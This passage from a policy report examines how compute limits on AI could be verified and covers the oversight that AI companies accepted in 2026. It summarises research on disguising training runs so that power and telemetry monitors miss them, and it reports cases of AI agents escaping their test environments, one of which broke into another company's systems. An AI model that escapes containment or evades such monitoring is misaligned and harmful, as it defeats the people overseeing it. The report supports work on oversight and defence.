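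It is difficult to decide how much doubt justifies a shutdown, because a faulty sensor could make honest work look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous cases: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding closer monitoring of the disputed work, pausing the cluster, and imposing partial penalties. A license would have to set a time limit for each step, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run before the company's lawyers answer a request for an explanation.

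### What works with present chips

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Most of the other methods they studied would need years of research first, but they argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that can't get a reliable remote signal from a chip can send someone to look at it.

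Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six ways to verify compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and they don't give a date for that.

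*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the most pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that scattered data centers can train large models together with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. On this basis it concludes that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

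The proposal has two main parts. Data centers would install hardware built only for verification, which would collect the evidence. States would then set up a data center that all sides have checked, possibly on neutral ground, to analyze the evidence without revealing private information. Much of the plan's appeal is that suspicious governments can examine a device with one simple job more easily than a complete AI chip.

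These estimates disagree less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and intrusive access, which can substitute for much of the missing equipment. Harack and colleagues want a system that governments would accept even at their most secret sites, and nobody can build such a system quickly.

| Method | With present chips | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, guarded entrances | Possible now | Access and trained inspectors |
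| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Possible now | Evidence of how well they work |
| Verified power-off | Possible now | Governments willing to order it |
| Power and network measurement | Sensors can be added to existing chips | Tests on large clusters and protection against tampering |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Possible in principle | Trusted computers and better tests for forged records |
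| Controls inside the chip | Existing features are probably too easy to defeat | Two to five years of development, then installation |

### Controls inside the chip

The chips Aguirre proposes, which would stop working unless they had permission to run, could also keep a signed log of their own work. Inspectors would then need far less equipment around the chips and fewer visits. The log would also give the most exact information, because every other method infers from outside what a chip is doing.

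But chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high official certification. Chip designers care most about speed, and nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion, and the world now has many times that number.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimates that good protection would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, who adopted the estimate, explain that it assumes a capable government that may try to cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Data centers would then need the new hardware. Supplying new chips might take four years, but Scher and colleagues hope that governments could retrofit existing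 chips in one to two years if they already know where the chips are. Development and retrofitting together would therefore take three to seven years.

Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in November 2025, more than a year after the estimate, and did not shorten it. In a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip for secret modifications, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique is good enough against a highly capable adversary. The chip's owner might cheat, but a rival government could also fear what the designer or manufacturer had built in.

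A separate security processor might arrive sooner. In one design, it sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

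The pace of this work depends on funding. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in research grants for such devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of chip mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. Colossus 2 cost thousands of times as much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about hardware verification between states. The optimists expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

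### Inspecting without taking the secrets

A thorough inspection could expose almost everything an AI company wants to protect. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous training run. Chatbot records contain customers' private questions, and some of those customers may be armies or intelligence agencies. A company might trust its own government with this information, but it would be unlikely to trust inspectors from a rival country.

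Hashes solve part of the problem because the inspectors hold no readable data until they ask for a record. Even then, they needn't see the record themselves. Baker and colleagues describe a small trusted cluster that could test it for them. The inspectors supply and run the computers, so they can trust the tests. The operator controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out. The cluster can take in large amounts of data but releases only a small result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

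That works well for a fixed test but badly for an investigation, where each answer can raise a new question. Human inspectors would need to see more, and they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these investigations, since the operator could ensure that their memory was erased afterward. Both sides would first have to agree that the AI inspector was competent and had no hidden loyalties, which may be as hard as agreeing on the chips.

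Some recent chips support another remedy, confidential computing. Each side encrypts its data so that only a program both have approved can use it, and the chip then signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute used this method to run AI safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organization OpenMined. The UN board warns that confidential computing probably can't keep secrets from every government. It may be secure enough for a national regulator to inspect a domestic company long before the United States and China can rely on it to inspect each other.

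The operator also has to worry about the inspectors' equipment, since a power meter could contain a transmitter. Baker and colleagues would have both sides approve one simple design, watch the manufacturing, and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection.

Military sites are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive facilities to have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also give each government a reason to call its most important data centers sensitive, and automated monitoring is the part that still needs the most development. The treaty could limit these risks by capping how much computing a country may place under the lighter rules, or by keeping ordinary AI services out of military buildings so that inspectors seldom need to go there.

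### Monitored sites and hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in a July 2026 paper and found broad agreement on conventional inspection methods. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include rerunning declared jobs. The proposals focus less on finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the harder problem in the long run.

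They conclude that preventing violations inside monitored sites stays manageable as the training threshold falls. Inspectors watch every chip individually, so a lower threshold doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. It does raise costs, because more people have the means to break the rules. If monitoring leaves too much doubt, the operator can shut the whole site down.

This holds for counting chips and keeping them switched off, but it is less convincing for measuring what they do. The 2 million unexplained chip-hours in the example above were a small problem at a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a serious one at 10^24. Unless the measurements improve as fast as the threshold falls, inspectors will have to rely more often on switching chips off. The public would then lose some of the AI services the license was supposed to protect.

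The paper analyzes published proposals and does not report a field trial. Koopmanschap and Barten treat MIRI's combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors, reruns and power-off as technically sufficient without testing it. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Koopmanschap and Barten have more evidence for their pessimism about hidden sites. They cite a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centers look much like other commercial buildings from outside. After allowing for chips that governments could probably trace, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for, about two-thirds as many as Colossus 2 holds in H100-equivalents.

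Inspectors at licensed facilities can't find chips hidden elsewhere. But if governments track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock stops growing. It would then shrink as chips wear out or become obsolete, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, although better algorithms would make the remaining ones more useful.

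## 2025 and 2026: serving AI to the public from licensed facilities

Governments would have to decide what licensed sites may do even if they found every hidden chip. Running AI models for the public would be the sites' main lawful use, and it is the hardest part of the exception to write into a license. A popular service needs thousands of times as many chips as MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities.

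### What a billion users need

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, each accounting for 10,000 tokens a day. A token is a piece of text, about four characters long in English, that a language model reads or writes in one step. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each token. Each of these active parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The service then performs

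10^9 users × 10^4 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day,

or about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If each H100 achieves 25% of its 16-bit speed, the company needs about 93,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, is 18 times as high, but it includes research and training.

The service would perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap on training, every 12 hours. It would reach a looser cap of 10^26 FLOP in 50 days, and in a year it would perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than it took to train Grok 4. A license therefore has to be based on what a site's computing is for, not on its total amount.

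Limiting the size of models wouldn't remove the need for large sites either. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects that training and running smaller models would still take huge amounts of specialized hardware.

Demand also varies over the day. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, the company has to install about 185,000 H100s, and half of that capacity is spare on average. The spare half could perform another 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The company would want to use it for research or training, and inspectors would have to make sure it didn't.

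### How much computing goes to inference

Stricter rules on training would leave more of a developer's computing capacity idle. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and about $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the total, on inference. The estimate relies on projections that the press reported late that year.

The final training runs of released models take less than half of the money spent on research and training. They took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If Anthropic was in the same range, final runs took only 6% to 14% of its total computing bill. A license that blocked only those runs would leave most of the chips in use, while one that allowed only service to the public would idle about 60% of them unless the company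 found more customers.

These proportions may have changed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company spent on computing in all of 2025. That figure doesn't separate training from inference.

### How training and inference differ

In inference, text passes through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much per token as inference.

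Training also needs more memory than inference. At 16-bit precision, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and a server running it needs some extra memory for each open conversation. Common training methods store several more numbers for every parameter, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 3 chips to hold the parameters for inference and 20 to hold everything stored for each parameter in training.

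Training and serving differ even more in network traffic. When several copies of a model train together, they have to combine their proposed changes after every step, and each copy's changes take up about 200 gigabytes. Copies that serve the public only need to receive questions and send answers. All the text in the billion-user example comes to about 40 terabytes a day, an average of 3.7 gigabits per second, which a single fast network cable could carry.

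In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. Serving a chatbot doesn't produce this regular pattern because users' requests arrive at random.

### Tests of telling them apart

In 2026, researchers ran several tests to see if they could recognize these differences without looking at anyone's data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a program to separate training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

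At that rate, about 2,800 of the chatbot's 93,000 chips would at any moment look as if they were training. Inspectors couldn't ignore that many alarms, because 2,800 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. They could look for chips that set off alarms repeatedly, although an unusual but legitimate job might also set off repeated alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari then alternately improved the disguises and the detector over five rounds. In the last round, the person hiding the training could study how the detector worked. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurements, so that neither looked mostly like training. The detector caught every disguise it had seen examples of, but only 43% to 87% of the new ones from that round. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several chips. This is encouraging because a large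 training run needs many chips, though the largest machines tested had only eight.

An operator who controls the software could forge these readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip is mostly moving data.

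The hardest disguise to detect was training only a small add-on to the model and hiding the short updates among long stretches of inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flagged the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson's detector, which needs no examples of disguises, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training across five kinds of disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the samples in which the model was writing text. Kimpson set the alarm level using 340 samples of honest work, but slipping in 18 samples of training made the detector miss one kind of hidden training.

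In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second beat in a whole site's power use to avoid putting a probe on every chip. Their program follows the beat as it speeds up and slows down. It needs only two meter readings a second, and it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Varying the amount of work in each training step was the best way to hide training. The most effective version concealed it in 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of those runs, with false alarms on about one in a thousand days without hidden training. This method also nearly doubled the computing that a small test model needed to reach the same quality.

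Doubling the cost would discourage a company from hiding a frontier run, but it would matter much less for a run at MIRI's cap, which costs only about a million dollars. Even disguised, such a run would take about 14 hours on 93,000 H100s, and the program caught only 75% of disguised runs within six hours.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data because companies keep measurements of real sites secret. In their simulation one job took 90% of the AI power, so the results don't show whether the meter could detect a training run on a tenth of a busy site. They also warn that power use follows a regular pattern in some legitimate inference, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. A license that relied on this meter would need to give such customers a way to explain their power use.

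### Sites that only serve

The simplest option is to license some sites for inference only. Inspectors would then treat any training there as a violation, without having to measure how large it was.

Part of the industry already separates serving from research to some degree. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move this capacity to research. A developer that can't choose what the chips do would find it harder to train on them secretly. The cloud company could still train on them secretly, and some cloud companies develop their own models.

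An inference-only license would stop customers from adjusting a model at the site where they use it. It would also stop the company from training during quiet hours, so the public would pay for chips that sit idle at night. It wouldn't prevent a sudden breach, since the 93,000 chips serving the chatbot could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in under eight hours.

### Slower links and slower chips

Physical limits could make training impractical even if the operator wanted to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict the speed of the links between chips, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones with 2025 algorithms.

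For example, an operator could divide the 93,000 H100s into about 1,450 groups of 64. Links inside a group would be fast, and each group would have a 25-gigabit connection to the rest of the site, which could easily carry ordinary chatbot text. But if the operator tried to train one model across all the groups, each group would need about a minute to send its 200 gigabytes of changes to the model after every step. A step normally takes about a second, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

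Inspectors would like this option because they can see and count cables. But a group of 64 chips can still train by itself. At 40% utilization, it would take about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 45 days to reach 10^23, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Slow links also don't prevent training with methods that rarely exchange results, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on such methods.

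The legitimate services most at risk are those that spread one very large model across many chips. Some companies also process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another, sending each conversation's working memory between them. Both practices would need larger groups of chips or faster links, which would also help with training.

The draft would also let the technical body slow the chips. Text generation is often limited by how fast memory delivers the model's parameters, so a chip might generate text almost as fast with its arithmetic speed cut to a quarter. Training would take about four times as long. Processing long prompts would also slow down, because the chip handles many tokens at once, which uses its full arithmetic speed.

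### Lists of approved models

Restricting a site to approved models would address the separate danger that it might run a model someone trained illegally elsewhere. The regulator would keep a hash of each approved model's weights, and the site could load only weights that matched. Inspectors would confirm this by rerunning a sample of declared jobs. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so the first list could consist of models that companies finished before the agreement began.

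Approving models by hash is difficult because developers change them all the time to fix errors, improve safety training and make special versions for customers. Changing a single parameter produces a new hash. If 10,000 business customers each adjusted a model once a month, the regulator would have 10,000 new entries to approve each month.

It could exempt small changes. MIRI would let developers train without approval below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train the model in the example on about 17 billion tokens. Few customers would need more. That is also more than enough training to remove a model's safeguards, so an exemption that large would keep the paperwork manageable but make the list much less useful.

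A list of approved models also doesn't cover how people use them. Someone could use the same weights to answer a student's question or to design a better training algorithm.

### Metering and caps on speed

Aguirre's permission scheme, in which chips stop once they use up an approved allowance, could also meter inference. In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep The Future Human, he suggests counting time, FLOP or possibly tokens. He would start with quarterly estimates from companies and eventually require a signed count of the computation behind every output.

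Counting both tokens and FLOP would help inspectors find hidden training. The billion-user service should use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for its 10^13 daily tokens. If the chips performed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, the operator would have to explain the extra 5 × 10^23. The comparison can't be exact, because long conversations take more computation per token. A 5% error could hide 10^23 FLOP of training a day, enough to reach MIRI's cap in ten days.

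A meter could also interrupt a legitimate service during a crisis. If the allowance covered a normal day's use and demand doubled, the chatbot would stop halfway through the day. An emergency reserve would prevent this, but the operator could use it for something else.

Aguirre would also limit how fast any one AI system can run. He argues that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but regulators can measure and verify it, so limits on it can serve as a firm backstop when other rules fail. He thinks capping both total computation and the rate of inference could probably prevent runaway superintelligence.

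The chatbot would stay under his cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, since it uses less than a quarter of that for all its users together. The cap would also allow large teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second with the example model uses about 10^13 FLOP/s, so ten million of them could work together as one system. A cap low enough to stop 5,000 agents from cooperating would be 2,000 times stricter, and it would also apply to a company that used 5,000 agents for customer service.

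The regulator would also have to define what counts as one system, because an operator could otherwise run a hundred separate teams, each within the cap, that passed notes to one another. A fixed cap would also permit more work each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same computing could do about 75% more agent work than a year earlier.

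Aguirre accepts that limits on computing are blunt. He thinks they probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits are quite low. He would combine them with strict legal liability and licenses based on capability.

### When inference is part of training

All of these options rest on the assumption that running a model is separate from creating one, which is less true than it used to be. Reinforcement learning uses inference (running the model) to generate many attempts at a task. A grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to favor what worked.

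Suppose a model writes four attempts for every one that the developer trains it on. Writing them takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training, and the training takes 6, so inference accounts for 57% of the computation. Writing text also uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilization for writing and 40% for training, inference would take 84% of the chips' time. Real figures vary a lot between developers and tasks, but these are plausible enough to show that a site running only inference could contribute most of the computing for a training run.

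Inference-only sites could generate the attempts far from where training happens and send the text to a small training cluster, which would periodically return an updated copy of the model. Slow links would be enough, since a full copy of the model takes only about a minute to send at 25 gigabits per second. If the rules counted only the updates, a developer in this example could use 2.3 times as much computing as the training cap appeared to allow.

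Aguirre's accounting would close this gap by also counting the computation that produced the training data. But applying it requires knowing what happened to the text after it left the site. A developer that uses its own chips could give inspectors its records, but a cloud provider can't tell whether a customer who downloads a billion answers is studying them or training on them.

Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs included ordinary training, training across several chips and deliberately disguised training, but had no category for reinforcement learning, so the tests don't establish how it would look to a sensor. A detector should be able to spot the updates to the model if they happen on the chips it watches, but it would not flag a site that only generates the attempts the model learns from.

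### More capable without retraining

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if it writes more intermediate reasoning before answering. Scher and colleagues saw an early sign of this in OpenAI's o-series models and warned that it could weaken an agreement that focuses on training. A regulator might approve a model after testing it with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, and the operator might then allow 100,000, so the approval would have to state how much reasoning it covered.

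A limit on reasoning would also affect ordinary users, because reasoning helps most with difficult medical, legal or programming questions. Longer answers require more chips. If the average user's daily tokens rose tenfold, the example service would need 930,000 H100s instead of 93,000, and inspectors would have many more chips to supervise.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. It found no comprehensive framework for governing the computing that models use after training. A licensing agency can therefore draw on well-developed proposals for regulating training, which is easier to recognize, but has few for inference, which is becoming harder to judge.

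### Agents that do AI research

The most serious use of inference would be running AI agents that do research to develop more powerful AI. The billion-user service processes enough text to keep about 2.3 million agents working around the clock at 50 tokens a second. Diverting 1% of that capacity would support about 23,000 agents, more than four times the 5,000 or so technical researchers at the leading AI companies. An agent doesn't match a human researcher in every respect, but a company could use a very large number of agents for research without a noticeable drop in public service.

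The number of AI agents that could run at once is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to use agents this way. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic puts AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He takes the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A license that forbade such work would therefore hurt a developer much more than canceling a few training runs would.

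Scher and colleagues concede that controlling inference would require "more invasive measures" than their limits on training. They argue this is a reason to stop early, before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to know what people are asking it to do, which they can't learn from a sensor on the power cable.

AI companies already monitor some conversations, for instance to catch users who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that monitoring is, or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. AI research would be harder to recognize than these requests, because much of it looks like ordinary programming and data analysis. Inspectors looking for it would have to read a lot of innocent work, including companies' private code.

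A narrower rule could apply only to a developer's own use of its models. The developer has the training code, the unpublished algorithms and the large clusters on which to test new ideas, so its internal agents pose the greatest risk. A license could require the developer to run these agents on separate chips, log their tasks and keep their number below a set limit, while the public's conversations remained private. Outside customers could still use a public service for AI research, but they would need large clusters of their own to test the results at scale, and the concentration limit would apply to those clusters.

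## 2026: the oversight AI companies have accepted

A license could require a developer to log what its research agents do, but the log is of little use unless someone outside the company can check it. In 2026 the leading AI companies accepted several kinds of outside scrutiny, nearly all of it concerning their models and procedures. The table ranks kinds of oversight by how far they reach into a company and gives the closest real arrangement for each.

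| Oversight | What an outsider learns | Closest real arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | That a model or site exists | Notice to the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Self-reporting | What the company writes down | Incident reports under California's SB 53 |
| Outside audit | Whether the company's account fits its records | The White House Accord, METR's reviews of Anthropic |
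| Scheduled inspection | What officials see on a visit | On-site reviews under US export rules, European financial regulators' visits to cloud providers |
| Continuous measurement | What instruments record between visits | None for AI chips |
| Resident inspectors | What happens on an ordinary day | None for AI, but nuclear plants and large banks have them |

### Registers and self-reports

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document how long the training took and how much computation it used, which is the quantity a training cap would limit. But the developer calculates this figure itself and doesn't have to account for how it used its other chips.

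Europe also has something close to a register of sites. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred AI chips, must report their energy and water use every year. The rule covers much smaller sites than most proposed concentration limits would. But it is an energy efficiency rule, and operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state receives only these summaries, but few other laws cover AI systems that a company has not released.

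Self-reporting depends on what a company notices and whether its managers act on it. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The best-known case is OpenAI's, in which a model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

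Companies and their allies also resisted a longer government review. A draft of the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing proposed a 90-day window instead of 30, and President Trump delayed signing it after industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected, according to PPC Land. Trump said at the time that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

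### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

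- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
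- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump described it as morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. A company that announced an audit but never commissioned one might face claims that it had deceived customers or investors, but that would be a weak, indirect sanction.

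The companies largely wrote their own terms. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support. That helps explain why the terms are easy to meet. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

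The original text had no dates. A White House task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, met the companies on December 3 and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
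| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

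### What the auditors would check

An audit of controls checks whether a company follows its own rules. If a developer requires staff to review every security alert within a day, the auditor can sample the alerts and report, for example, that staff reviewed 97% of them on time. This is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a training run that never produced an alert, because the auditor starts from the company's records.

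AI companies will also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit clause a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. No equivalent board oversees AI auditors.

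### Amazon, Microsoft and the owners of the buildings

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the Accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies develop their own AI models, so they could have joined as developers. They also own two of the world's largest cloud businesses, and their absence as cloud providers matters more for a licensing regime.

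Even if they had signed, the data centers would not have come under review, because the Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and places no duty on cloud operators as such. Google signed, but its commitments cover its own models, not what customers do with the chips they rent from it. The same is true of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its role as landlord of the first Colossus site. Nvidia signed without promising to track the chips it sells, although some proposals would make chip sellers responsible for authorizing their use.

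In 2023 Microsoft proposed that data center operators check their customers and possibly report large training runs, but the Accord includes neither measure.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has much more power than the White House task force. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the model through the developer's software interface or to its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

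One duty does extend to hardware, because a developer whose model poses a systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission could therefore ask how a developer guards the building that holds the model's weights. The developer has this duty even if another company runs the building, but the duty doesn't cover how the developer uses the chips.

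The Commission could use these powers to look into the cases in which AI agents escaped from Anthropic's and OpenAI's test environments, by asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's network is operating in real-world conditions. Also, if the model was already on sale somewhere in the EU, the developer's duties for it had begun.

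The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape isn't deliberate. The second depends on which model was running, and the lawyers have a good case if it was unreleased.

The answer matters beyond these two companies because the training runs that a concentration limit is meant to control all take place before release. If the exemption covers those runs, Europe's strongest powers over AI apply only after the most important decision inside the data center has been made.

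### METR inside Anthropic

The deepest outside access to an AI company in 2026 came from a voluntary arrangement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks several times that year.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. For a second review, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. When METR (2026) published this review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

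METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers). Four of the Accord's six signatories had therefore let an outside evaluator examine unreleased models months before they promised to hire one.

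The largest review came in the autumn, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

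METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those numbers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

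Readers can see from that table how much evidence is missing, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves. This matters because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Another expert might reach a different estimate from the same data.

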